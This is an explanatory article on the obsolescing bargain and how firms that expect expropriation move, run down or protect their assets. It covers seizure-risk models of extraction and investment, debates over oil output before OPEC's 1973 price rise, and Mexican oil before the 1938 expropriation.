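# The Obsolescing Bargain and Asset Flight by Firms Expecting Expropriation

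## The obsolescing bargain and a firm's choices before a seizure

The obsolescing bargain is the shift of bargaining power from a firm to a government after the firm has made an investment it cannot withdraw. Raymond Vernon of Harvard University described it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. His idea became the best-known explanation of why governments in the 1960s and 1970s reopened, and often cancelled, their agreements with foreign oil and mining companies. The host government is the government of the country where a firm invests, and the home government is that of the country where the firm is based. Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, with or without compensation. Nationalization is expropriation, or compulsory purchase, that puts a firm or a whole industry under state ownership.

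If the shift is as regular as Vernon thought, a firm can foresee a seizure, sometimes years ahead, and prepare for it. It can move assets, or the legal title to them, out of the government's reach (asset flight). It can also cut maintenance, exploration and new investment so that there is less to take (running down). Oil companies, copper companies, a rum maker and a French bank have faced this choice, as have, more recently, a chip maker in the Netherlands and an AI company that left China. The firms that train the most capable AI models may yet face it because of proposals for public stakes in American AI companies. Whether such preparations work depends a good deal on why bargains fail.

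### How a bargain goes bad

Vernon's book came out of a Harvard research project on multinationals that he coordinated, begun in 1965. Its main thesis was broader than the obsolescing bargain. As Lorraine Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Vernon thought multinationals and states were both legitimate but bound to collide, because a multinational operates across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state governs within its borders and answers to its citizens. The obsolescing bargain was his account of that collision in mining and oil. Vernon later complained that nearly everyone remembered the book's title but hardly anyone remembered its contents.

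The argument starts with a government that has ore or oil in the ground but lacks the money and skill to extract it. A foreign company has both, and can take them to another country if it dislikes the terms. So the first bargain favours the company, for example with low taxes and a long concession. The terms also have to compensate it for the risk of drilling and finding nothing.

The company then builds a mine, a railway and a port, none of which it can take elsewhere. This spending is a sunk investment, meaning that the company cannot recover it by selling or moving what it bought. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets at this stage as hostages. The company bears the loss if the venture fails. Once the venture succeeds, the risk that justified the generous terms has passed, and the public sees a foreign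 company sending large profits abroad. Meanwhile, local people learn the work, and local firms appear that could do some of it. The government comes to think that it is getting too little for what it gives, and it reopens the terms. It may begin with higher taxes and, at the extreme, end with complete expropriation. This can happen without a dishonest minister or a change of ideology, although either would speed it up.

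The obsolescing bargain is based on what economists call the hold-up problem. One party must first spend money on something worth far more inside the deal than outside it, and the other party can then demand new terms. Suppose a smelter costs $100 million to build and will bring the firm $130 million over its life, after running costs and the agreed taxes, for an expected profit of $30 million (ignoring interest). Once the smelter is built, the firm could get only $10 million by dismantling it and selling the parts. The original $100 million is gone whether the firm stays or leaves, so it will keep operating under any terms that bring it more than $10 million. The government can therefore raise its take by almost $120 million before the firm does better to leave. A firm that foresees this does not build, and the country loses a smelter that would have benefited both sides. Even if the government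 signs in good faith, it cannot bind itself or its successor to resist the temptation to take more later.

Two private companies in one country can go to court over a broken contract, but a foreign investor has no court with authority over the host government. In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) identify this gap as the root of political risk abroad. If nothing else restrained governments, they would seize everything and nobody would invest in a foreign country. Tomz and Wright review possible reasons this does not happen, though scholars dispute most of them. Investors might band together and refuse to return, but any investor outside the quarrel has a motive to break the boycott. Each might instead decide separately not to trust the government, which needs no coordination. Home governments also sometimes intervene, and before the Second World War they occasionally used force to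 recover their citizens' direct investments abroad, which they did not do for holders of foreign government bonds.

For a firm's own planning, the most important restraint on seizure is the one it can build into the business. Tomz and Wright observe that once local workers can run a plant, it can keep operating long after the investor has left, and the gain from seizing it is large. But a plant may also depend on things the owner has to keep supplying, such as components from another part of the company or the judgement of managers it employs. If the owner can stop supplying them and nobody else sells them, the plant loses much of its value when the government seizes it.

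### What a firm can do beforehand

A firm that expects to lose its property has roughly six courses open to it, and it can follow several at once.

- It can hide who owns the property. The German chemical company IG Farben held its American business through a Swiss company before the Second World War; the United States seized the business in 1942 all the same.
- It can move assets. When Canada adopted its National Energy Program in 1980, foreign oil companies shifted drilling rigs out of the country.
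- It can run assets down. A mine owner who expects to lose the mine in five years has no reason to pay for a shaft that will reach ore in ten.
- It can take profits out sooner, for instance by having the local subsidiary pay all its earnings to the parent as dividends and borrow from local banks for whatever it needs.
- It can keep know-how outside the country, so that the plant stops without a part, a formula or a team of engineers that only the parent can send.
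- It can give third parties a stake in its survival. The American copper company Kennecott did so in Chile, and Theodore Moran's study credits its allies with winning it nearly full compensation in 1971, when its rival Anaconda got nothing.

Eden and colleagues add some milder variants from the business literature. A company can make the government a partner, ally with local firms, or spread its manufacturing over several countries so that no single plant gives a government much leverage.

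Know-how held abroad and well-placed allies make a seizure less attractive by reducing what the government would gain or increasing what it would lose. Early dividends have much less effect on that calculation. They save the owner money if a seizure comes, but they may also hasten it, because large remittances to the parent company help persuade a host government that it has a poor deal, according to Eden and colleagues' summary of the theory. Letting assets run down carries a similar risk, since a government that watches a mine decay gains a grievance and a public argument for taking it over.

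In the Canadian episode, oil companies moved assets, cancelled new investments and enlisted the United States government on their side. Eden and colleagues, drawing on a 1986 study by Jenkins, report that the companies defeated the program, but it is hard to say which of the three tactics was responsible. It helped that drilling rigs, unlike oil wells, can be moved.

### How the theory has fared

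Vernon published his theory during the largest wave of expropriations since 1900. *Expropriations of Foreign Property and Political Alliances* (2020), a comparative history of seven countries in Latin America and Africa, identifies three waves of seizures of foreign property in that period: one in the 1920s and 1930s, the largest in the 1960s and 1970s, and another early in the twenty-first century. In the largest wave, natural resources (including farming) made up about 40 percent of expropriations, manufacturing 27 percent, finance 12 percent and trade 5 percent. About 90 percent were selective, meaning that the government targeted particular firms or industries.

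The selectivity is evidence for a bargaining theory. A government acting on a general hostility to private or foreign property would have taken everything, as Communist governments did in Eastern Europe after 1945. The shares by industry don't measure the risk per firm, because they don't account for the number of firms in each industry. Manufacturing's 27 percent could mean that factories ran a real risk, or only that there were many foreign-owned factories to choose from.

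Vernon's sequence leaves out a government's need for domestic supporters of a seizure, who expect a reward. In Mexico, Venezuela and Chile, the supporters were organized labour. In Ghana and Nigeria, they were local business owners, and the law made foreigners sell shares to citizens instead of handing them to the state. In Zambia and Tanzania, the push came from inside the government and the ruling party. Two companies with equally sunk investments may therefore face different dangers, depending on who would gain from their removal.

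The best-known test of the theory outside mining and oil is Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), which used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturing companies in 49 developing countries. Kobrin measured the outcome of each bargain by the percentage of the subsidiary that the parent still owned. Vernon's theory claims that terms follow relative bargaining power and that this power shifts towards the host government over time. These two claims are hard to tell apart in oil and copper. Kobrin found good support for the first claim but did not find a built-in shift towards the government, and firms in high-technology industries were best able to maintain their bargaining position.

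Ownership is a narrow measure, because a government can leave a firm's shares alone and take its profits through taxes or price controls, and the firm would still count as a winner. Even so, other studies found similar results. Eden and colleagues cite Vachani's study of American, British and European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, when the government was forcing foreign owners to give up shares. Subsidiaries with more advanced technology and larger investments did better at keeping their terms over repeated rounds of negotiation. Eden and colleagues also cite Bennett and Sharpe, who found something close to the reverse of what Vernon described among car makers in Mexico. The government was strongest before the companies came in, while they still wanted access to its market. The companies grew stronger once they had local suppliers and dealers who depended on them.

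I think factories are less exposed to the obsolescing bargain than mines mainly because what the parent firm contributes needs continual renewal. The usual explanation is that a factory is smaller than a mine and easier to move, and that its owner's knowledge is harder to copy. Copper ore stays the same for decades, so a country that has learned to mine it doesn't need to be taught again, whereas a car plant cut off from its parent will be building last year's model within a year. As long as the parent keeps bringing something new that the host wants, the host has a reason to keep the bargain, and the process Vernon described never reaches its later stages.

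By the early 2000s, when Eden and colleagues wrote, most scholars of international business thought the theory was no longer useful. Expropriations had fallen sharply after the mid-1970s. Few governments still screened foreign investors at the border, and many competed to attract them with subsidies, so there was often no entry bargain left to become obsolete. Bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to treat each other's investors decently, had also multiplied. They gave companies commitments they could hold a host government to after investing.

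Eden and colleagues proposed keeping the elements of Vernon's theory but dropping his conclusion that a firm's terms worsen after it invests. In their "political bargaining model", a firm and a government each have goals, resources that the other wants, and constraints such as treaties or earlier contracts. They bargain repeatedly over taxes, trade rules and regulation as well as ownership, often alongside rival firms and campaign groups. Whoever has more usable power in a given round comes closer to its goals. The obsolescing bargain becomes a special case, "useful but rare". The model describes a car maker's dealings with a modern government better than Vernon's sequence does, but it predicts less. A mining company could use Vernon's theory to predict which way its terms would move, and roughly why, whereas under the revised model it must first assess everyone's resources and constraints.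 The paper does not test the model.

Vernon's last book on the subject, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), treated the calm of the 1990s as temporary. He expected host governments to go back to asking foreign companies, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden reports that he thought investment treaties promised little and were easy to breach. He worried in particular about Asian governments that were opening large public utilities to foreigners for the first time, while political risk insurance encouraged investors to come in too fast.

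Vernon's worry applies well to power stations, which cannot be moved and often sell all their electricity to a single state utility under a long contract. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, from a Stanford University program on energy, reviews privately built plants of this kind, which had spread to more than fifty emerging countries. Investment in them rose sharply during the 1990s and collapsed after the Asian financial crisis late in the decade. The collapse alone does not prove Vernon right, because a financial crisis can drive investors away even when governments keep their commitments. Results for investors also varied widely from one country to another.

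The count of seizures gives him firmer support. Expropriations in developing countries began to rise again in the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s. Mining and petroleum were again the most exposed, and seizures tended to rise and fall with the prices of the companies' products. Although they doubted the theory, Eden and colleagues pointed to Russia and Venezuela as places where governments had recently turned against foreign companies.

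Counts of nationalizations may also miss many expropriations. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2021) separates open nationalization in developing countries from 1960 to 2006 from quieter methods, such as a forced sale or a contract renegotiated under pressure. Governments that had to answer to a legislature and the public nationalized less, but they were nearly as likely as other governments to use the quiet methods, which outsiders find hard to tell from a voluntary deal and which may never need a vote. A forced renegotiation is what Vernon described, short of outright seizure. The fall in nationalizations after the 1970s is therefore weaker evidence against his theory than it looks, at least for countries with working legislatures.

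The theory still gives firms that run mines, oilfields and power stations good reason to expect worse terms later. It gives much less reason to a firm that depends on a steady supply of new technology from abroad, and the evidence from manufacturing suggests that such a firm's bargaining position may even improve after it arrives.

### A firm facing its own government

Nearly all this work concerns foreign companies. A domestic firm can also make investments it cannot recover, and its own government can exploit that in the same way, but the firm may never have had an entry bargain. It grew up under the country's laws, perhaps with subsidies and public contracts, and the government did not need to attract it with a generous concession.

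A domestic firm usually has a political advantage over a foreign one. Tomz and Wright note that foreign nationality limits what an investor can achieve through a host country's domestic institutions. A domestic firm's owners and employees can vote, and its managers can lobby without being accused of acting for a foreign power. Legislators may also own shares in it, and Esberg and Perlman cite research suggesting that politicians with investments of their own are more willing to resist expropriation because they stand to lose from it.

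Outside the country, foreign firms have the advantage. The oil companies in Canada could call on Washington, and when Argentina expropriated a Spanish energy company in 2012, Spain's foreign minister protested in public. A domestic firm has no second government to complain on its behalf, and it cannot ordinarily use an investment treaty against its own state. It can try to get some of that protection through foreign companies. Esberg and Perlman point to work by Betz and Pond on domestic firms that protect themselves through financial links with foreign companies, a version of the third-party strategy in which the third party is foreign.

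The largest difference between a host government and a firm's own government is how much of the firm each can control. A host government can seize the mine, the refinery or the local office, but the parent company, its patents and most of its senior staff remain abroad. A firm's own government has authority over the head office and the people who run it. If it takes the parent's shares, it also gains control of the foreign subsidiaries, unless the owners have already transferred them out of the parent's ownership. Some firms go further with an inversion, which moves the company's legal home abroad while its owners and operations stay largely where they were.

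By 1998, Vernon thought this kind of conflict was growing. Companies in Europe and Japan had long carried public duties as part of a settlement with labour and the state, but they were becoming more willing to leave. According to Eden's summary, Vernon saw them threatening their own governments that they would leave unless they received more privileges.

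## How the risk of seizure changes investment and extraction

A firm that expects a seizure has to weigh money it can have now against money it may never receive. Three numbers are enough to describe the choice. The seizure risk, p, is the firm's estimate of the chance per year that the government will take its assets. The compensation share, c, is the fraction of the assets' value, from 0 to 1, that the government would then pay. The interest rate, r, is the rate the firm could earn on a safe investment.

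### Seizure risk as a higher interest rate

Suppose an asset will be worth V next year. With probability 1 − p the firm still owns it and has V. With probability p the government has taken it and the firm has cV. The expected value is

(1 − p)V + pcV = V × [1 − p(1 − c)]

If p is the probability of seizure over the next year and c is the share of value the firm would recover as compensation, the risk multiplies next year's expected value by 1 − p(1 − c). The firm then divides by 1 + r, where r is the interest rate, to get the value today. A higher p therefore acts like a higher r, since both reduce the present value of future income. With interest at 5 percent, a seizure risk of 10 percent and no compensation, the firm should plan as if the interest rate were 16.7 percent, because 1.05 divided by 0.9 is 1.167.

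If the risk of seizure is 10 percent a year, an owner has about a 35 percent chance of still holding a mine after ten years. A shaft that reaches ore only in the tenth year therefore loses about two-thirds of its expected value, while a repair that pays for itself within a month loses almost nothing.

Suppose the firm could sell the ore in a deposit for 100 now or 115 next year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The table gives the value today of waiting for the 115.

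| Seizure risk per year | No compensation | Half compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| 5% | 104.0 | 106.8 |
| 10% | 98.6 | 104.0 |
| 20% | 87.6 | 98.6 |

The firm should wait whenever the expected value of waiting is above 100. Without compensation, this is true only if the probability of seizure, p, is below about 8.7 percent. If the government would pay half the value, the limit doubles to about 17.4 percent.

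The same arithmetic applies to upkeep. Suppose maintenance costs 10 now and returns 13 next year. Without compensation for seizure, it stops paying once the risk, p, rises above about 19 percent, because 13 × (1 − p) is then less than the 10.5 the firm would have by banking the money. At a risk of 12 percent, this owner would extract the ore faster but still maintain the machines. The order depends on the numbers chosen, but firms usually cut the spending with the lowest or slowest return first.

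Compensation restrains the firm only if the payment depends on the condition of the mine it leaves behind, including how much ore remains. If the government will pay a fixed sum regardless, the firm gets that sum whether or not it has dug out the ore or mended the pumps. The sum then doesn't affect the firm's choice, and the limits go back to 8.7 and 19 percent.

The formula also treats p as unrelated to prices, which is wrong for oil. Mahdavi (2014) finds that states are most likely to set up national oil companies when oil prices are high and when other countries have recently nationalized. An owner who waits for a better price is therefore also waiting for the conditions in which a government is most tempted to act. Suppose next year's value is equally likely to be 90 or 140, so it still averages 115. If the seizure risk is zero at the low price and 16 percent at the high one, the average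 risk is 8 percent, below the limit of 8.7 percent. But the expected value of waiting is 103.8, less than the 105 from selling at once and banking the money.

Most firms face much smaller risks than these in an ordinary year. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, cite an estimate that developing countries expropriated about 20 percent of the value of foreign investments without compensation between 1956 and 1972. Spread evenly over seventeen years, that is about 1.3 percent a year. The true rate was higher, because some of the investments were made partway through the period, but it was probably well below 8.7 percent. Only a firm with a specific reason to expect a seizure, such as a governing party that has promised one, would change its plans as much as the example suggests.

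### Why an owner might extract faster

The deposit in the example illustrates a rule that the economist Harold Hotelling set out in 1931. Owners of a mineral will leave it in the ground only if they expect its price, after extraction costs, to rise at least as fast as the interest rate. Otherwise they do better to dig it up, sell it and bank the proceeds. If the deposit might be seized without compensation, the price must rise faster, by a factor of (1 + r)/(1 − p) each year, or 16.7 percent in the earlier case. When prices are not rising that fast, owners sell more now. The extra sales lower today's price and leave less to sell later, which raises future prices until waiting is worthwhile again.

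Ngo Van Long's *Resource extraction under the uncertainty about possible nationalization* (1975) models a single owner who knows that a seizure may come but not when, and whose risk can change from year to year. The owner extracts more at first than under secure ownership. Output then falls more steeply, and the deposit runs out sooner unless the government takes it first. This became the standard view among economists, according to *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, which also describes the evidence for it as mixed. That paper models firms that share one deposit and do not know beforehand which of them the government will exclude. A firm that is allowed to stay will have fewer rivals for what is left, which gives each firm some reason to extract more slowly before the exclusion.

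Long's result also assumes that the owner can move the proceeds abroad, as Konrad, Olsen and Schöb pointed out in *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation: The Role of Swiss Bank Accounts* (1994). Suppose instead that the proceeds must stay at home, where anything the owner buys runs the same risk of seizure as the resource deposit. Selling now then gives an expected 105 × (1 − p) next year, and waiting gives 115 × (1 − p), so waiting is better at any p below 1. Konrad and colleagues find that extraction is efficient in this case, but that the threat makes owners save too little, since a government cannot take back what they have already consumed.

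Early extraction therefore depends on asset flight, because rushing to sell makes sense only if the owner has somewhere safer to put the proceeds. A foreign company has its home country, but a domestic owner under strict exchange controls may have no safer place. The controls would protect the ore from early extraction, but they would also discourage the owner from saving or building anything at home.

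### Why an owner might extract more slowly

The example so far assumed that the ore cost nothing to reach. Suppose instead that the firm must first spend 100 on a well that will bring in 30 a year for five years, starting next year. With interest at 5 percent and no seizure risk, that income is worth about 130 today, so the firm drills. If there is a 10 percent risk each year of seizure without compensation, the income is worth only about 97, so the firm does not drill. The same risk that led an owner to sell accessible ore sooner therefore also deters the firm from investing to reach more.

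Y. Hossein Farzin showed in 1984 that a higher interest rate can slow the extraction of a mineral if extraction needs enough capital, and seizure risk has the same effect. In the short run, the pumps and pipelines are already in place and the firm can only decide how hard to run them, so output rises. As they wear out, the firm doesn't replace them, and output falls below what a secure owner would produce. Which effect is larger over the life of a field depends on how much of the cost comes before production starts.

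A related question in climate policy is whether oil producers who foresee the end of demand for oil will flood the market beforehand, a possibility economists call the green paradox. Kellogg, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a model of world oil supply that includes both the rush to sell and the fall in investment. With the best-supported inputs, the fall in investment outweighs the rush. Producers extract substantially more overall only if their investments pay back quickly and their discount rates (the interest rates they use to value future income) are about as low as the rate on US treasury bills. The discount rates must be low because a producer that cares little about the distant future is not holding much oil back for it, and so has little to bring forward. The analogy with seizure is imperfect, since falling demand affects every producer, while a seizure transfers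 the oil to a new owner who can go on selling it.

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested the two predictions against each other. Because p can't be observed directly, they inferred it from politics. Using 3,225 yearly observations of countries, they estimated how the share of output a country invested varied with its type of government and with the frequency of events such as revolutions, purges and constitutional changes. With income, schooling and openness to trade held equal, parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of national output than monarchies. The average country in the sample invested about 16 percent. Bohn and Deacon then weighted each political feature by its effect on investment and added the results into an index of ownership security.

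Bohn and Deacon next used the index to explain what countries did with their oil and forests. The oil samples had between 640 and 690 yearly observations. They left out Communist countries, whose figures looked unreliable, and countries with more than a quarter of their output offshore, where costs are very different. For drilling, they controlled for the oil price, the depth and quality of a country's oil, its land area, and its geology, which they inferred from the share of wells that struck oil or gas. A one-standard-deviation increase in security, a common measure of a typical difference between countries, was associated with a 46 percent increase in the number of wells drilled each year and a 25 percent increase in output from known reserves. Both results contradict the simple version of Long's prediction.

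The results for forests are what Long would have expected. Cutting down trees takes labour but little equipment, so the risk of seizure has little investment to discourage. Across 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, riskier countries lost more forest. A one-standard-deviation difference in security was associated with a difference of 2.32 percent in the five-year change in forest area, about half the average change. The version of the study that Deacon and Bohn published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000 kept the main conclusion that insecure ownership speeds up the use of some resources and slows the use of others.

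Bohn and Deacon's comparison is mostly between countries, so it is weaker evidence about what one company does when its own position worsens. When they controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, their index of ownership security no longer had a significant effect on drilling or production. When they examined 25 countries individually, more secure ownership went with faster production in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, and with slower production in Iran, Iraq and Oman. The index made no significant difference in the other eighteen. Security in the three Middle Eastern countries was low and changed often, which may be why the short-run rush to extract dominated there. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, generalizes that pattern to the whole Middle East, arguing that tension there should raise oil output. The rest of Bohn and Deacon's sample gives little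 reason to extend the pattern further.

Another of Bohn and Deacon's results suggests that a single p is too crude for oil. When they replaced the index with its separate parts, output was higher under democratic governments, but also where political assassinations, guerrilla war and constitutional changes away from democracy were frequent. They interpret the type of government as reflecting the risk to equipment, and violent events as reflecting the risk to the reserves themselves. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result. Their data also don't separate private companies from state ones. By the 1980s governments owned much of the oil in the riskier countries, and a state company need not fear seizure by its own government, though its managers may still lose their jobs if the regime changes.

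### Did oil companies overproduce before 1973?

Late in 1973 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the average price of crude oil to about $10 a barrel, more than four times the price earlier that year. Johany (1979), in *OPEC and the price of oil*, offered an explanation based on seizure risk, while most people blamed a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to restrict output.

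Until around 1973, foreign companies decided how much oil to pump. They were increasingly unsure of keeping their concessions, so they discounted future income heavily and had reason to sell early. The host governments then took over decisions about output and price, and the companies became little more than contractors. In the earlier example, a company facing a 10 percent risk of seizure sells its deposit for 100 now, while a government, which faces no such risk, holds out for 115. Johany concluded that the change of owner would have cut output and raised the price even if OPEC had never existed. Johany's earlier thesis, *OPEC is not a cartel*, had used a simple probability model to show a very large gap between the companies' discount rates and those of the governments.

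Johany made a further point, similar to the one about Swiss bank accounts. Exporting governments invested much of their oil money in the countries that bought the oil. If those countries made the investments more secure, the governments would have less reason to keep oil in the ground, and the price of oil would fall.

Mead (1979), in *An Economic Analysis of Crude Oil Price Behavior in the 1970s*, also used property rights to explain the price. According to Pouris's *What Role, If Any, Did OPEC Have in Oil Pricing*, Mead looked for signs that exporters with money to spare were cutting output from 1974 to 1977, just after the price jump, so that needier ones could keep selling. He found no coordinated control. This is evidence against a cartel, but it doesn't establish how much the companies would have pumped before 1973 with secure concessions.

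The main reply to Johany is Adelman's (1986) argument, in *Oil producing countries' discount rates*, that the exporting governments also had high discount rates. They had committed most of their income in advance, sometimes more than all of it, and had hardly any other revenue, so they resembled companies deep in debt. They also faced political risk. If Adelman is right, the oil passed from one impatient owner to another, which removes the main cause in Johany's explanation. Adelman thought that high discount rates could raise or lower the rate of extraction, depending on costs, and that they pushed a cartel towards a policy of "take the money and run".

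The effect on investment is another problem for Johany's argument. Higher output before 1973 needed new wells, pipelines and terminals, and a company that expected to lose them soon had reason not to build them. Overproduction is most plausible in fields where the companies had already paid for the equipment. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* finds signs that companies in Venezuela shortened their planning horizons from 1958, some seventeen years before nationalization was complete. But a shorter horizon can lead a company to drill less as easily as to pump more.

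Statistical tests have not settled the matter. In 1985 James Griffin compared four explanations of OPEC members' output, including property rights, using quarterly data from 1971 to 1983. According to *A Note on Modelling Opec Behavior 1983–1989* (Youhanna, 1994), Griffin found that a loose cartel, whose members partly shared out the market, explained production best. But his data begin only two years before the price jump, so they cover little of the period in which the companies are supposed to have overproduced. Smith's *Inscrutable OPEC* later showed that the standard tests could rarely distinguish collusion from competition with the available data. Using a different test, Smith found strong evidence of cooperation among OPEC members.

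Pouris thinks other causes, namely booming demand, general inflation and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, would have produced a price shock without OPEC, perhaps at a slightly different time. The price also roughly doubled between early 1979 and early 1980, after the governments had taken control, so a change of owner can't explain that rise. Companies in danger of losing their concessions probably gave less weight to the future, but Johany's further claim that they pumped more oil than secure owners would have remains unproven.

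### Deals that make seizure less tempting

In the models above, the firm takes the seizure risk as given and adjusts its output. But the risk partly depends on the firm, because a larger investment gives the government more to gain from seizure. Eaton and Gersovitz built their theory on this dependence. In their model, a country produces with labour, capital and management. Foreigners supply some of the capital, which the government can seize, and some of the management, which it cannot. After a seizure, the foreign managers leave and no other foreigners replace them. The government compares its income under the agreement with the foreign investors with what the country could produce by running the seized plant with its own managers.

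Suppose that seizure saves a country $1 million a year in payments to foreigners for every $10 million they have invested, and that losing the foreign managers costs it $5 million a year. The country therefore gains from seizure only once foreign investment passes $50 million. Investors who can work this out will stop at $50 million, even if another $30 million would be profitable under secure ownership. The country then seizes nothing, but it still goes without the extra $30 million. A count of expropriations can therefore understate the damage, because it leaves out the investment that the threat of seizure deters.

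A penalty for seizure can then help the host country. If seizure also carried a penalty of $2 million a year, investors could safely invest up to $70 million. Eaton and Gersovitz show that a heavier penalty raises the host country's income when many investors compete, but lowers it when there is only one possible investor. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015) give a reason to doubt investment treaties, which work partly as such a penalty. If a few poor countries sign, the rest may be pushed into signing too, and all of them may end up worse off than if none had.

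In this model, training local managers can reduce foreign investment. If training lowers the country's cost of losing foreign managers from $5 million to $3 million, for example, the safe level of investment without a penalty falls to $30 million. The country's total income may also fall. This is close to Vernon's account of local people learning the work, except that the investor expects this and invests less from the start.

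Eaton and Gersovitz show that investors may also choose a technology that would not be the cheapest under secure ownership, because it leaves the government less to gain from a seizure. For example, they may build a plant that is nearly useless without the parent company's engineers. Such a design can make it safe for the company to invest more than it would have with no threat of seizure, so a large investment doesn't always mean that a firm feels secure. In the basic model, where everyone foresees everything, seizures never happen. To produce them, Eaton and Gersovitz add uncertainty about how well local managers could run the plant. The company invests before it knows this, and the government decides whether to seize the plant after finding out.

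Their model covers a single round, while real governments and companies deal with each other for decades. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, studied the repeated case, where no court can enforce the contract, so the bargain lasts only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. The government will leave a plant alone if the future income it expects from the company is worth more than the plant is today. The company therefore starts with a small investment, so that a seizure would gain the government little, and schedules the government's income for later. As those payments draw nearer, the government would lose more by breaking the bargain, and the company can safely build more. Investment starts below the efficient level and grows, in some cases reaching it, while the company's expected future returns decline.

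In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company plans for that decline, even though it looks like the obsolescing bargain. A company can agree at the start, at least tacitly, to worsening terms in order to avoid losing everything, and fighting every tax increase would undo the arrangement that protects it. The arrangement works only if the government cares about later income. A minister who expects to be out of office in a year has little reason to care about taxes due in ten, and Eaton and Gersovitz note that a country whose government changes often may be unable to build a reputation.

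The oil industry offers some support for Thomas and Worrall's theory. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, collected data on all the major oil companies' assets that started production between 1974 and 1999. Where property rights were weak, investment, production and tax payments all came later, as the theory implies. The late taxes are the weakest evidence, because most oil taxes follow production and would come late whenever production did. Companies that had watched the seizures of the 1970s could also have invested late out of caution, waiting to see how a government behaved before committing more money.

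## Mexican oil before 1938

Mexico produced about 193 million barrels of oil in 1921, a quarter of the world's output and second only to the United States. Ten years later its share was 3 percent. Foreign companies owned nearly all of the industry. They had known since 1917 that the new constitution made the oil under their land the property of the nation, and on 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated almost all of them. The earlier decline is consistent with a high risk of seizure, which should lead owners to pump what they can reach and invest less and less. The wells were also filling with salt water, and historians have long argued about which cause mattered more.

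### Two decades of warning

Most of the American and British companies arrived under Porfirio Díaz, who dominated Mexico from 1876 until a revolution drove him out in 1911. Under his mining laws, a company that bought or leased land also got the oil beneath it. Article 27 of the 1917 constitution restored the old Spanish rule that wealth under the soil belongs to the state. It took effect on 1 May 1917, and for the next eleven years the companies, the Mexican courts and the US government argued over whether it covered land acquired before that date.

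*Expropriation of American Oil in Mexico* (Post, 1952) recounts how legal protection for the companies' oil holdings kept changing. In August 1921 the Mexican Supreme Court ruled that Article 27 of the 1917 constitution was not retroactive, but the ruling protected only land on which the owner had already spent money to get at the oil, so the companies' untouched reserves remained exposed. Talks with the United States in 1923 widened the protection. A petroleum law of December 1925 narrowed it again by making owners exchange their titles for fifty-year concessions, which the companies feared a later government would shorten. The Supreme Court struck down parts of that law in November 1927, the Mexican Congress amended it in January 1928, and the US State Department declared the dispute practically over.

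Some companies still invested heavily. Standard Oil of New Jersey (Jersey Standard, now ExxonMobil) bought its first Mexican producer for nearly $2.5 million late in 1917, months after Article 27 took effect. Brown (1993), in *Oil and Revolution in Mexico*, found no sign that Article 27 worried E. J. Sadler, the executive who went to run the business. By 1922 Jersey Standard had $32.6 million invested in the business. Royal Dutch-Shell paid a reported £10 million in 1919 for control of Mexican Eagle, the largest British producer, known in Mexico as El Águila.

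Their boldness doesn't prove they felt safe. One of Jersey Standard's early wells could produce 76,000 barrels a day. At the 1920 Mexican price of just under a dollar a barrel, such a well could bring in the price of the whole company in about five weeks, before costs, if enough tankers were available. A firm can accept a large yearly risk of seizure on an investment that pays back so fast. The slower, more expensive investments of the mid-1920s are better evidence of whether the companies feared seizure.

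### Salt water or politics

*When the Law Does Not Matter* (Haber, Maurer and Razo 2003), a study of the industry from 1911 to 1929, makes the best-known case for geology. It concludes that informal protections mattered more than the law on paper. An industry's technology can make it hard for a government to take over, and foreign governments may enforce property rights that local law no longer recognizes. The oil companies in Mexico could also respond to a tax increase by holding back output together, denying the government revenue that at its height supplied almost a fifth of its income. On this view, the companies' loud complaints to Washington were part of their defence, so they are poor evidence of real alarm.

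The argument rests on company accounts, drilling records and trade statistics. Noel Maurer's *The Empire Struck Back* reprints much of this evidence and continues the story to the 1940s. The accounts cover five companies that together produced 76 percent of Mexico's oil in 1918. The measure is each company's fixed assets (land, buildings and equipment). Total assets could mislead, because a company preparing to leave might sell its equipment and keep the cash, which would leave its total assets unchanged.

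If the companies had cut investment out of fear and this had caused output to fall, investment should have fallen before output. But output peaked in 1921, and the fixed assets of every company in the sample peaked later.

| Company | Peak year of fixed assets, in current prices |
|---|---|
| Mexican Petroleum | 1924 |
| Mexican Seaboard | 1925 |
| Mexico-Pánuco | 1930 |
| Penn-Mex | 1930 |
| Mexican Eagle | 1931 |

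Adjusting for inflation makes the pattern less consistent. In Maurer's index of the real value of total assets, Mexican Eagle peaked in 1914, before the constitution. The other four still peaked between 1925 and 1931.

American exports of drilling equipment, pipes, casings and tanks to Mexico give a second measure of gross investment. They are a fair guide because Mexico made none of these goods itself. These exports began to decline only in 1925, four years after output did. Drilling held up even longer, with companies drilling 79 exploratory wells in 1917, 317 in 1921 and 808 in 1926.

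They were finding less and less. In 1921, 64 percent of the new wells produced oil, against 39 percent in 1926. Dividing the daily capacity of each year's new wells by the number of successful ones gives about 18,000 barrels per well in 1921, 3,400 in 1924 and fewer than 900 in 1930. (Maurer's text gives the yearly totals as if they were averages, so that a single well in 1921 appears to outproduce the world.)

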